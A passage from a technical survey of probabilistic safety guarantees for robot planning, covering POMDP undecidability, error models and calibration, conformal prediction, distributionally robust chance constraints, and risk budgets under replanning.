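With four looks it is 0.991. If the mission has to succeed with probability 95%, the robot must therefore plan at least two looks from the start. A planner that considers only the next look would assign it no value and never take it.

A classifier's error rates give the probability of each possible classification result, which is all that a POMDP planner needs. Kantaros and colleagues write that a planner cannot predict label uncertainty before the mission because that would require images that do not exist yet, but this is true only of the actual result. They chose fixed paths with replanning to avoid the computation that POMDP methods require, and their robots switch to a separate exploration mode when no valid path exists. In Taheri and Aksaray's product, sensing is exact, so a second look is unnecessary.

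### Why no algorithm solves every case

The threshold question for POMDPs is whether any policy reaches a target with a probability above some number c. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every POMDP if the mission has no time limit.

The proof turns questions about computer programs into planning problems. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses programs for two-counter machines, which have only two whole-number counters but can carry out any computation, given enough time. Each program can be turned into a POMDP in which the robot's actions spell out a supposed record of the program's run, and random changes in the hidden state test whether the record is correct. Every step produces the same observation, so the robot learns nothing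 and its policy is just a sequence of actions. If the program halts, the robot can push the success probability above c by repeating the correct record enough times, but if the program never halts, no sequence of actions achieves this. An algorithm for the threshold question could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

No algorithm can approximate the best success probability in every POMDP either. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, recall that no algorithm can distinguish all POMDPs where this probability exceeds 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3. If the robot only has to stay out of the isolation room forever, however, an algorithm can approximate its best probability of doing so in any POMDP. An algorithm can also decide whether some policy reaches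 the target with probability exactly 1.

Undecidability rules out a method for every POMDP, but a particular one may still be easy, as the two rooms show.

### What practical methods give up

A deadline makes the question decidable, because the robot then has only finitely many possible histories. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) calls the finite horizon the natural setting for exact guarantees. But successes after the deadline no longer count. A robot with time for one look at the two rooms has at most a 90% chance of success, although with unlimited looks its chance would approach 100%. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Every known exact method can take exponential time. With four actions and two observations, there are about 10¹⁸ possible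 histories of 20 steps.

Point-based methods compute the value of acting well at a sample of beliefs and use these values to estimate or bound the values at other beliefs. The error depends on how densely the sample covers the beliefs that the robot may reach, and the proofs that bound this error rely on discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a success after 459 steps counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so the planner can ignore the distant future. The result is a discounted score, but a chance constraint needs the undiscounted probability of success. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the model checkers PRISM and Storm compute valid upper and lower bounds on that probability, but that the bounds are not guaranteed to meet.

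A finite-memory controller stores one of a fixed number of memory states instead of a full belief. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example in which three states look identical and the robot must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. With one memory state, the controller can only choose "up" with some fixed probability and "down" otherwise. With two, it can alternate between "up" and "down", which meets the requirement.

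For the two rooms, a controller can keep looking until the odds reach 81:1 in favour of one room. It needs three memory states, for odds of 9:1, 1:1 and 1:9, and succeeds with probability 98.8%. With five memory states, it can wait for odds of 729:1 and succeed with probability 99.86%. More memory raises this probability further, but finding the best controller of a given size is NP-hard. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026) notes that no algorithm can determine in general how much memory a task needs.

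Zhou and colleagues plan for tasks that never end, such as patrols. They use the fact that whether a robot can succeed with certainty depends only on which hidden states are possible, not on how likely each one is. Their planner looks for sets of hidden states in which one shared policy always succeeds, and takes the probability of such a set as a lower bound on the probability of success. In the two-room problem, a robot that knew the labels would always succeed, but the certified bound is only 0.9 before the robot observes anything, because "go left" and "go right" are different policies. The planner raises the bound by searching through future observations.

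### Fixed labels make the problem easier

The undecidability proofs rely on a hidden state that keeps changing at random, whereas a room's label stays fixed. Fijalkow and colleagues proved in February 2026 that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target to any precision in what they call posterior-deterministic POMDPs, where a robot that knows the current state can always work out the next one from its action and observation. A robot that knows its position and moves among rooms with fixed labels meets this condition even if its detector is noisy. Adding the task automaton preserves the condition because the automaton's next state follows from the label. The two-room choice is a version of the tiger problem, a standard test for POMDP planners that Fijalkow and colleagues include in this class. The result no longer applies if patients move between rooms or the robot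 loses track of its own position.

A related model treats every possible labelling of the map as a separate environment, exactly one of which is real. According to *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026), such models avoid important undecidability barriers. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that approximates the best success probability in the worst environment, but its memory use can grow doubly exponentially. The number of environments is also a difficulty, since ten rooms with four possible labels each give more than a million.

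The 2026 planner of Ho and colleagues is for robots with realistic dynamics. Its belief covers the labels and the automaton state together, so it treats a room's label as the same on every visit. In their example, a drone checks three forest sites for fire and must leave by one exit if there is a fire and by another if there is none. It can observe from above the trees or descend for a more accurate view. The algorithm builds a tree of possible movements and observations, concentrating on the policies that look most promising. It can stop at any time and return a policy with a lower bound on the probability that the whole task succeeds, a mission-level guarantee that the thresholds of Kantaros and colleagues do not provide. With unlimited time, the policy approaches the optimum. The guarantee assumes that the drone follows its planned motion exactly and that the planner knows the detector's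 error rates at every viewing region.

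## Where do the probabilities come from, and what if they are wrong?

Every bound so far depends on an error model, which describes how large the errors in the robot's estimates are and how often they occur. For the delivery robot, this model is one number, the standard deviation of 0.2 m for the wall's position. If the true standard deviation is 0.3 m, a robot that stops at 4.535 m touches the wall in 6% of runs instead of 1%. The planner has calculated correctly from a wrong number, so nothing in its output reveals the problem.

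### From labelled data to an error model

Engineers usually build an error model by having the robot estimate the wall's position many times while a more accurate instrument, such as a motion-capture system, records the true position. The average difference between the estimates and the true position is the bias, which software can subtract, and the spread of the differences gives the standard deviation. For a pose estimator, which returns a position and an orientation, the same procedure gives a covariance matrix. For an object detector, engineers also count missed objects and false alarms.

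With 50 labelled measurements, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10%. If it is 10% too low, a plan with a calculated risk of 1% has a true risk of 1.8%.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) notes that most formal approaches model vision with simple error probabilities and noise parameters. Some researchers build detailed models of one sensor, such as an aircraft's landing camera or a racing car's lidar. Han and colleagues' belief-space planner takes a middle approach, using Gaussian noise that depends on the robot's position.

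A neural network can also estimate the standard deviation σ of its error e for each image. Training minimises the average of log σ + e²/(2σ²). The first term penalises a σ that is too large and the second penalises one that is too small, so the best value matches the typical error. But a network usually makes smaller errors on its training images than on new ones, so the σ it learns can be right for the training images and too small for images from the robot's camera.

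Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, which engineers can check on separate data. If the stated standard deviation is 0.2 m and the errors are Gaussian, 68% of the errors should be smaller than 0.2 m. If the true standard deviation is 0.3 m, only about 50% will be, and a hundred measurements are enough to reveal the difference. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern image classifiers tend to be overconfident. They removed much of the discrepancy by dividing a network's raw scores by one constant fitted on separate data.

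### How errors in the model change the risk

Overconfidence and heavy tails do the most damage at small risk levels. Heavy tails make large errors much more frequent than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. The table shows how often the wall is nearer than the planned limit in two cases. In the first, the errors are Gaussian, but their standard deviation is 0.3 m instead of the assumed 0.2 m. In the second, the standard deviation is 0.2 m, as assumed, but the errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails.

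| Planned risk | True risk, standard deviation 0.3 m | True risk, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.64% |
| 0.0001% | 0.077% | 0.19% |

Heavy tails barely matter at 1%, but a plan for one failure in a million fails almost two thousand times as often as intended.

Checking calibration only in the middle of the distribution can mislead. Of these heavy-tailed errors, 82% lie within one stated standard deviation (0.2 m) of zero, compared with 68% for a Gaussian, so the stated value looks too large. If an engineer reduces it to 0.14 m so that 68% of the errors fall within one standard deviation, the true risk of the 1% plan rises from 1.4% to 3.4%. For a small δ, the calibration check has to cover the tail, where data are scarce.

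A covariance matrix doesn't capture every perception error. The planner creates constraints only for objects that the detector reports, so the robot keeps no margin from a box the detector misses. Suppose a box stands in front of the wall in 10% of deliveries and the detector misses 5% of boxes. Then, however large a margin it keeps from the wall, the robot drives into a box in 0.5% of deliveries, which is half the permitted risk.

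Errors that persist over several frames make a filter overconfident if it treats them as independent. Suppose a robot averages 100 images, each with an error of 0.2 m standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.02 m, and a margin of just under 5 cm keeps the chance of touching a wall to 1%. But if a shifted map causes the same error in every image, the standard deviation is still 0.2 m, and a robot using that margin touches the wall in 41% of runs.

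Finally, the conditions may change after the engineers collect their data. The robot may get a new camera, or work in winter when the sun shines straight down the corridor. An error model that was correct in the test building may then be wrong in any of the ways above.

### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onwards. It bounds a new error by comparing it with past ones and needs no assumption about the shape of their distribution. For the delivery robot, let the error be the distance by which the wall is nearer than estimated, with a negative sign if the wall is farther away. The engineers record n such errors, called the calibration set, and sort them. They then take the k-th smallest as the margin C, where

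k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The robot stops at least C short of the estimated wall.

The guarantee requires the n old errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 values is equally likely. Independent errors from the same distribution satisfy this. The proof then takes three steps:

- Sort all n + 1 errors together. By exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
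- The new error is at most C exactly when its rank is at most k.
- The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ because of how k was chosen.

Ties between errors can only raise the probability.

The k-th smallest error exists only if k ≤ n, so the calibration set must contain n ≥ (1 − δ)/δ errors. That means at least 99 errors for δ = 0.01, 9,999 for δ = 0.0001 and 999,999 for δ = 0.000001. Fitting a Gaussian model to 50 measurements can give a margin for δ = 0.000001, but only by assuming the shape of a tail that nobody has observed.

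With 99 calibration errors, the margin is the largest of them. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the margin averages 0.50 m, slightly more than the exact value of 0.465 m. But it varies between calibration sets, and in about one set in eight it exceeds 0.6 m, so the robot cannot reach the bay.

The method can also include missed objects if the engineers record each miss as an infinite error. With 1,000 calibration scenes and δ = 0.01, k is 991, so the margin is finite with up to nine misses. It is infinite with ten, because no margin can compensate for a detector that misses 1% of objects. If the engineers leave misses out of the calibration set, the bound covers only the objects that the detector finds.

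### A conformal region inside an STL planner

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, use such bounds to plan among people or vehicles that the robot cannot control. A neural network predicts where each agent i will be at each future time t. The calibration data are complete recorded trajectories, and each trajectory receives one score:

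R = max over t and i of (prediction error of agent i at time t) / σₜᵢ

The constant σₜᵢ is the largest error for that agent and time in the training data. Without it, errors far in the future would dominate the maximum and make the regions for the near future needlessly large. If C is the conformal bound on R, every agent stays within C × σₜᵢ of its predicted position at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

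Because each sample is a whole trajectory, errors can persist from step to step without invalidating the bound. It also means that 10,000 images from one drive do not count as 10,000 samples. Using a single score for all times and agents reduces the data needed. A mission with 20 steps, one pedestrian and δ = 0.01 needs 99 calibration trajectories, but it would need 1,999 if the planner bounded each time and agent separately and added the risks.

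In the planner, each predicate must hold for the worst position of the agents within their regions:

min over y in the regions of μ(x, y) ≥ 0

If the predicate requires a distance of half a metre from a pedestrian, this adds the region's radius to that distance. For other convex predicates, Yu and colleagues replace the inner minimisation with the equations that its solution must satisfy. These equations make the program non-convex even when the yes/no variables are fixed. The rest of the encoding uses big-M constraints, as in C2TL. As with the probabilistic tube, the whole formula holds whenever all agents stay in their regions, so the guarantee covers the whole mission.

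Two simulations tested the planner with δ = 0.15. Each used 2,000 generated trajectories: 500 for training, 500 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. In the first, a heating controller had to keep a hall within 5 °C of two meeting rooms for an hour, while people in those rooms changed the temperature as they liked. The table shows the results for plans that the controller computed once at the start.

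| Objective | Test cases with a plan | Plans that met the specification | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least heating effort | 1,000 of 1,000 | 95.5% | 0.15 s |
| Greatest robustness | 927 of 1,000 | 100% | 1.79 s |

The guarantee allowed 15% of the plans to fail, and at most 4.5% did. The plans are conservative because an agent can leave its region without violating the formula. The error may be in a harmless direction or occur when the agent's position does not matter.

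In the second simulation, a robot had to stay within 2 m of a leader, avoid three obstacles and reach a goal region within 20 steps. It succeeded in all 1,000 tests. However, the leader affects the robot's task only through the distance rule, and the printed predicate for that rule takes a minimum where it needs a maximum, so it is true at any distance. This may be only a misprint, but if the program contains the same formula, the simulation did not test the prediction regions.

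In both simulations, the robot knows the other agents' current positions exactly, and the errors are only in predicting where they will go. The same construction would work for perception errors if the calibration data paired each estimate with the true position. The risk level is also far above the 1% or less that a robot among people would need.

### What the coverage is an average over

A conformal guarantee of 99% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Yu and colleagues point out that it may not hold for the particular set the engineers have. With 99 errors from any continuous distribution, the robot's true failure rate exceeds 1% for 37% of calibration sets and 3% for 5% of them. With 9,999 errors, the failure rate almost always lies between 0.8% and 1.2%.

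Engineers who want to bound their own robot's failure rate can use the largest of 299 measured errors as the error margin. The failure rate is then at most 1% with 95% confidence, which is a form of the rule of three.

The guarantee is also an average over situations, so the failure rate can be much higher in some of them. Suppose 5% of deliveries take place in dim corridors, where the standard deviation of the wall's position is 0.6 m, compared with 0.15 m elsewhere. With plenty of calibration data pooled from all corridors, the conformal margin is about 0.52 m and the overall failure rate is the guaranteed 1%. But the robot touches the wall in 19% of deliveries in dim corridors and in 0.03% of the others.

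Using a separate margin for each kind of corridor removes the difference. The margins are 0.35 m in good light and 1.40 m in dim light, so the robot can go further than before in most corridors but does not deliver in the dim ones. Separate margins require more data because each kind of corridor needs its own 99 errors. If one delivery in twenty is in a dim corridor, collecting 99 errors there takes about 2,000 deliveries.

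*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies this idea to systems that steer by camera images. The method bounds the neural network's error statistically, with a separate conformal bound for each part of the state space, because verifying such a system directly would require a mathematical model of every image the camera could produce. Reachability analysis then computes all the states the system could reach if its errors stay within these bounds. The test case was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The sets of reachable states were much smaller than with bounds that depend only on the time step.

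The division into parts affects how tight the bounds are. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) later used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and modifies the best candidates, to search for a good division. It reports less conservative results than earlier methods in two case studies. The search needs separate data. If the same errors both determine the division and supply the margins, the algorithm can draw boundaries that happen to make those errors look small, and the new error is no longer exchangeable with them.

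### When the robot's own choices change the errors

Choosing between options can have the same effect. Suppose a robot measures ten gaps that are equally wide, with independent errors, and drives through the one that looks widest. The robot has a 1% chance of overestimating any given gap's width by more than the conformal margin. But the gap that looks widest is the one with the largest overestimate, which exceeds the margin with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A planner does something similar whenever it searches for the route with the most clearance. Engineers can restore the guarantee by calibrating on the largest error among the ten gaps, as Yu and colleagues do with the largest error over all times and agents.

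Planners that seek out good measurements are especially likely to send the robot to places where the model underestimates the measurement noise, such as near a lamp that dazzles the camera.

Other agents may also react to the robot. Yu and colleagues assume that the agents' trajectories do not depend on what the robot does, and argue that this is reasonable if the robot moves so cautiously that pedestrians hardly change their behaviour. But if engineers record pedestrians around a slow robot and then use the data to justify a faster one, the errors in that data come from a different distribution than the errors around the faster robot.

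For such cases, Yu and colleagues point to robust and adaptive versions of conformal prediction. A simple robust version assumes a limit η on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A margin that fails with probability δ − η under the old distribution then fails with probability at most δ under the new one. For δ = 0.01 and η = 0.005, the engineers calibrate for a risk of 0.005, which takes 199 errors instead of 99. If η is 0.01 or more, no finite margin is enough. It is hard to know η before the robot has worked in the new conditions.

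The adaptive version, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, does not need such a limit. After each step, it loosens the next bound by a fixed amount if the last error exceeded its bound, and otherwise tightens it slightly. In the long run, the share of errors outside the bounds approaches δ, however the conditions change. This is weaker than a guarantee for the next mission. With a typical adjustment rate of 0.005 and δ = 0.01, the theorem limits the average share to 2% only after about 20,000 steps. The robot must also learn the true value after each step, which is easy for a pedestrian's predicted position but hard for the position of a wall that only its own camera measures.

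### Planning for the worst distribution

A distributionally robust chance constraint must hold for every distribution in a chosen set. Safaoui and colleagues use the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance. The required margin follows from a short argument. Let Z be the error divided by its standard deviation, so that Z has mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive t, if Z is at least k, then (Z + t)² is at least (k + t)². The average of (Z + t)² is 1 + t², so by Markov's inequality

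Pr(Z ≥ k) ≤ (1 + t²) / (k + t)²

The right-hand side is smallest for t = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to δ gives

k = √((1 − δ)/δ)

At δ = 0.01, the margin is 9.95 standard deviations instead of 2.33. For the delivery robot, that is 1.99 m, so it must stop at 3.01 m, almost a metre and a half short of the bay. It would need a standard deviation of 0.06 m to deliver with this guarantee.

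No smaller margin would work for every distribution in the set. In the worst one, the wall has a 1% chance of being 1.99 m nearer than estimated and is otherwise 2 cm farther away. A real sensor might behave roughly like this if it occasionally mistook one wall for another. If the engineers can rule this out, they can add assumptions about the distribution's shape. If it is symmetric with a single peak, an inequality that Gauss proved in the 1820s reduces the margin to 4.71 standard deviations.

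A constraint that is robust to the distribution's shape can still use the wrong standard deviation. If the true value is 0.3 m instead of the assumed 0.2 m, the bound on the risk rises from 1% to 2.2%.

Safaoui and colleagues simulated heavy-tailed disturbances from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. However, they set the risk level for obstacles at 0.1, where a single disturbance from this distribution requires a margin of only 0.95 standard deviations, compared with 1.28 for a Gaussian. The t-distribution's extra tail probability lies much further out, so the experiment does not show that heavy tails make a robust margin necessary.

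### Planning for distributions near the data

A more flexible set contains all distributions close to the recorded data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints* (Bahari Kordabad, Vlahakis and colleagues, 2025) allows every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of M recorded disturbance sequences. Its chance constraint covers the whole STL formula.

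They first replace the chance constraint with a condition on average robustness. If each predicate changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the disturbances, so does the robustness of the whole formula, because minima and maxima cannot increase the rate of change. Let L be this multiple. For many distributions, such a function rarely deviates far from its average, a property known as concentration of measure. The chance constraint therefore holds if

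average robustness − L × h⁻¹(δ) ≥ 0

where h(t) is an upper limit on the probability of a deviation greater than t. Over the Wasserstein set, the average robustness can be at most L × r lower than in the data, so the planner subtracts that as well. In effect, one margin covers random variation and the other covers limited data. They also develop an alternative that uses the Conditional Value-at-Risk and does not need h.

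For a Gaussian distribution that the planner knows exactly, a concentration bound gives a margin of √(2 log(1/δ)) standard deviations, or 3.03 at δ = 0.01. The same factor appears in the radius of the tube. The table compares the margins for the delivery robot when the errors really are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m.

| Method | What it assumes about the errors | Margin at δ = 0.01 | Furthest permitted point |
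|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian quantile | Gaussian, known standard deviation | 0.465 m | 4.535 m |
| Conformal, 99 errors | Exchangeable with the calibration set | 0.50 m on average | 4.50 m on average |
| Conditional Value-at-Risk | Gaussian, known standard deviation | 0.533 m | 4.467 m |
| Concentration of measure | Gaussian-type concentration, known standard deviation | 0.607 m | 4.393 m |
| Gauss's inequality | Symmetric, one peak, known standard deviation | 0.943 m | 4.057 m |
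| Worst case for mean and variance | Known mean and standard deviation | 1.990 m | 3.010 m |

Conformal prediction performs well in this comparison because it needs only a modest number of samples at δ = 0.01 and because the comparison assumes that conditions do not change. At δ = 10⁻⁶, it would need a million labelled errors.

The table leaves out the extra margin L × r for limited data, which can be much larger. The theorem of Bahari Kordabad and colleagues sets r in proportion to M^(−1/d), where d is the number of random quantities in the mission, or 2 if there is only one. For one uncertain wall, four times as much data halves r. For a robot with two-dimensional disturbances at each of 20 steps, d is 40, so halving r takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as much data. In practice, a designer who wants a usable plan has to choose a smaller r than the theorem requires, and so loses the theorem's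 guarantee.

The method still assumes that the average of exp(‖w‖ᵃ), where w is the disturbance sequence, is finite for some a > 1. This excludes the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier table. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues list exponential and log-normal distributions among those that qualify, but the average is infinite for both. The planner also needs to know the range of possible disturbances, or a set that contains it. If conditions change, the guarantee holds only if the new distribution is still within distance r of the old data.

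### Testing perception and control together

Engineers can also ask how accurate perception must be for the system to work. They can express this requirement as a perception contract, a bound on the estimation error that is sufficient to prove the rest of the system safe. For the delivery robot, the contract is that the wall is never more than 0.6 m nearer than estimated. The perception team can test this bound without knowing anything about the planner.

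For classifiers and detectors, whose errors are not distances, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses labelled data to build an interval Markov decision process, a model in which each probability is known only to lie within an interval. The model is conservative if the intervals contain the true probabilities. A second model describes the controller and the robot's motion, and includes every behaviour that the real system can show. Verification software combines the two models and searches for the worst probabilities within the intervals to obtain a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its specification.

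Suppose a robot must stop for a box and looks for it from far away and again from nearby. In tests, the detector missed 100 of 1,000 boxes at the far point and 10 of 1,000 at the near point. The 95% confidence intervals for the two miss rates reach up to 12.0% and 1.8%. If the two misses are independent, the robot misses the box twice with probability at most 0.12 × 0.018, or about 0.2%. Both intervals are correct with at least 90% confidence, by the union bound. If the misses have a common cause, such as a box in the same colour as the floor, the probability can be as high as 1.8%. To cover this case, the model needs a hidden state for boxes that are hard to see.

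*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* also verifies an interval model of the complete system, and adds a step that validates the model in the environment where the system will operate. The resulting guarantee combines a probability that the system is safe under the model with a confidence that the model fits that environment. Suppose the robot moves to another building, where its detector misses 15 of the first 300 boxes at the near point. The 95% interval for the miss rate there runs from about 3% to 8%, entirely above the 1.8% that the verified model allows, so the engineers have to collect new data and repeat the verification before they can rely on the bound in that building.

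## What happens to the guarantee when the robot replans?

Most robots replan as they move. They solve the planning problem, execute the first input, update the belief with new measurements and solve again, a loop called model predictive control. Each new plan can cover the same number of steps as the last (a receding horizon) or end at the mission's deadline, which makes it one step shorter (a shrinking horizon). Shrinking horizons suit tasks with deadlines because the planner can evaluate the formula over the states already visited as well as the planned ones. If the robot was in the loading bay at step 5, "eventually in the bay" is already true and later plans need not achieve it again.

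Replanning corrects errors, but the robot still needs margins, because a new plan without them can pass so close to an obstacle that the next small disturbance causes a collision. The robot executes a series of first steps from different plans, so a probability calculated for one plan does not automatically apply to what the robot does.

### A specification that changes with the belief

Sadigh and Kapoor built PrSTL around a replanning loop. At each step, their algorithm updates the probability distributions from sensor data, puts them into the formula's chance constraints, solves the resulting mixed-integer program and applies the first control input. Each measurement therefore changes which trajectories satisfy the formula, even though its wording stays the same.

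In their first simulation, a quadrotor had to take off, fly under a ceiling and land at another point. It did not know where the ceiling was, so a classifier estimated the position from a grid of points around the quadrotor, each labelled free or occupied. The formula required the quadrotor to be on the free side with 95% probability at every step. The first estimate put the ceiling too high, so the first plan went through the real ceiling. New labels corrected the estimate as the quadrotor moved. The 95% in the first plan was therefore wrong, and the quadrotor reached its goal without a collision because the correction came in time.

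A second quadrotor could climb only if its battery would stay above a minimum with 80% probability. It flew to its goal when the battery level was certain and stayed near the ground when the level was very uncertain. The goal was in the cost function, not the formula, so the quadrotor could abandon it without violating the formula.

In the third simulation, a car had to turn right at a red light while another car approached. The planner had the car turn first when the other car's speed was known exactly, but wait when that speed had a standard deviation of 0.4 and the required probability was 80%. Each optimisation took less than two seconds, but the time steps were 0.03 s for the quadrotor and 0.1 s for the car, so these times do not show that the method can run in real time.

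The planner looked 20 steps ahead and treated "always" as satisfied beyond that, which can be dangerous. Suppose a cart travels at 2 m/s, brakes at 0.5 m/s² at most, and plans two seconds ahead. It needs 4 m to stop. If a wall is 3.5 m away, a braking plan covers only 3 m within the horizon and looks safe, although the cart can no longer avoid the wall.

### Why fresh risk levels add up

Suppose a mission has 100 steps, the robot replans at each one, and every new plan is allowed a failure probability of up to 0.1%. All of a plan's risk can fall on its first step, for example because the robot is just passing an obstacle. The next plan is then allowed another 0.1%. The mission can therefore fail with probability up to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. This calculation does not require independent errors, because each 0.1% limit is conditional on everything that has happened so far.

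For the quadrotor under the ceiling, the last published picture shows the flight after 1.02 s, or 34 steps. A 95% probability at each step guarantees only a 0.95³⁴, or 17%, probability over all 34 steps. The true probability was probably much higher, because errors at neighbouring steps have a common cause, but the formula does not guarantee this.

The planner can preserve the guarantee by treating δ as a risk budget for the whole mission. After the robot executes each step, the planner subtracts the risk allocated to that step, and the next plan may use only what remains. The probability of failing at a given step is at most the amount subtracted for it, averaged over runs. Since the total subtracted never exceeds δ in any run, the mission's failure probability is at most δ, even if later allocations depend on what the robot has measured. Keeping the failure probability of the 100-step mission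 to 0.1% allows an average of 0.001% per step, which increases a Gaussian margin from 3.09 to 4.26 standard deviations.

Reusing the risk allocated to completed steps can push the total failure probability above δ. If the robot has not failed by the halfway point, a new plan with the full δ has a failure probability of at most δ from then on, but the original guarantee also covers the runs that failed earlier.

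Replanning can break a mission-wide risk limit if the planner ignores risk already taken, as happens in *PRO-SPECT* (Fowler, Er and colleagues, 2026). A drone visits a series of points in several tours, and a ground vehicle picks it up and recharges it between tours. Every tour must end before the battery is empty, and the user limits the probability that at least one tour fails. When the team replans, the algorithm reserves risk for the tours beyond the planning horizon, and Fowler and colleagues conclude that the limit for the whole mission still holds. But their formula does not deduct the risk of tours already flown. With ten tours and a total limit of 1%, each tour initially gets about 0.1%. If the team then replans one tour at a time, the formula permits 0.1% for the first tour, 0.2% for the second and 1% for the tenth, which gives a combined failure probability of 5.4%. Deducting the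 risk of completed tours would restore the 1% limit.

### Why the calculated risk moves

Even if the robot keeps its plan, new evidence changes the calculated risk. Suppose the delivery robot plans to stop at 4.535 m, where the risk of touching the wall is 1%, and takes a second measurement on the way. If the new estimate of the wall's position is again 5.0 m, the risk falls to 0.05%. If it is 4.8 m, the risk rises to 3%. The risk ends up above 1% in about 17% of runs and below it in the rest, and the average over all runs is exactly 1%.

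The general rule is the law of total probability:

average over all possible evidence of Pr(failure | evidence) = Pr(failure)

The calculated risk stays the same on average during a run if the robot follows a fixed policy, its belief is correct, and runs that have already failed are counted as having a risk of 1. Engineers can use this to test the error model. If the average risk rises over many runs of the same policy, the model is too optimistic.

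Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, turn this rule into a condition for replanning. At step k, the planner calculates the probability that the old plan would still succeed from the current state. The new plan must succeed with at least γₖ times that probability, where γₖ is a number just below or equal to 1. If the first plan succeeds with probability S₀, the whole mission succeeds with probability at least

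S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γₙ₋₁

where n is the number of steps. The proof applies the averaging rule once per replan. Switching plans multiplies the success probability in every state by at least γₖ, so it also multiplies the average by at least γₖ. The condition can always be met, because the robot can keep the old plan.

Wang and Gros tested the method on a simulated linear system with 11 steps, S₀ = 0.98 and every γ = 0.99. The guaranteed success probability was 88.6%, and 99.88% of 100,000 simulated missions succeeded. The failure rate was therefore only about a hundredth of what the guarantee permits, which they attribute to the cautious scenario method in their solver. Sampling also weakens the claim that a plan always exists, because the old plan may fail in one of the new scenarios even if its success probability is high enough.

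Another option is to decide the reactions in advance. *From Uncertainty Data to Robust Policies for Temporal Logic Planning* (Sessa, Frick and colleagues, 2018) computes a policy before the mission that specifies how each input depends on the disturbances observed so far. The initial guarantee already covers the robot's adaptations during the mission, but the robot can react only in ways that the policy's mathematical form allows.

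### Two controllers that replan

Farahani and colleagues combined STL with a shrinking horizon and gave each of N plans a risk of δ/N. Their controller had to keep a room above a reference temperature whenever it was occupied, over 24 half-hour steps with δ = 0.1. In 200 simulated runs, the controller never violated the specification.

| Controller | Fan energy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One plan at the start, no replanning | 1,337 kWh | 3.9 s |
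| Replanning for the worst bounded disturbance | 12.2 kWh | 33.5 s |
| Replanning with chance constraints | 2.5 kWh | 19.4 s |

The single plan wastes energy because it has to allow for twelve hours of disturbances before any are observed. The controller with chance constraints is also more cautious than necessary. Each plan divides its 0.42% risk among all remaining steps, although the robot executes only one of them. With equal division, the executed steps have a total risk of at most 1.6%, compared with the permitted 10%.

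The theorem behind this controller guarantees a success probability of 1 − δ if every replanning problem has a solution. Once an "always" formula has been violated, no plan can satisfy it, so this condition excludes most failures. The proof supports a more useful result, that a violation follows directly from an accepted plan with probability at most δ. The probability that the planner runs out of plans for other reasons must be added to this. The planner found a plan at every step in all 200 runs, from which Farahani and colleagues infer with 95% confidence that the feasibility probability is at least 98%.

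In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) recompute the risk shares at every step and also choose how strongly the robot corrects its deviations. The two choices interact because the margin is a nonconvex product of a Gaussian quantile, which depends on the risk share, and a standard deviation, which depends on the feedback. Earlier methods alternated between the two choices, with no guarantee of reaching even a local optimum. Barbosa and Löfberg instead prepare 125 feedback laws and use binary variables to select one. One version of their method takes logarithms to turn the product into a sum, which is convex at small risks. Two other versions use the inverse and the square root of the quantile.

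| Method | Mean time, no obstacle | Mean time, one obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 0.31 s | 0.35 s |
| Logarithm | 0.38 s | 4.9 s |
| Square root | 0.73 s | 9.2 s |
| Trying all 125 laws | 1.40 s | 224 s |

The computation times come from one simulated trajectory per case. They are a good reason to use the inverse version, which hardly slows down when an obstacle adds more yes/no variables. The guarantee is weaker because each plan is allowed a 15% joint risk over its ten steps and the next plan is allowed another 15%, so nothing limits the risk of the whole trip. Barbosa and Löfberg say they did not address whether a plan will always exist.

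### When no acceptable plan remains

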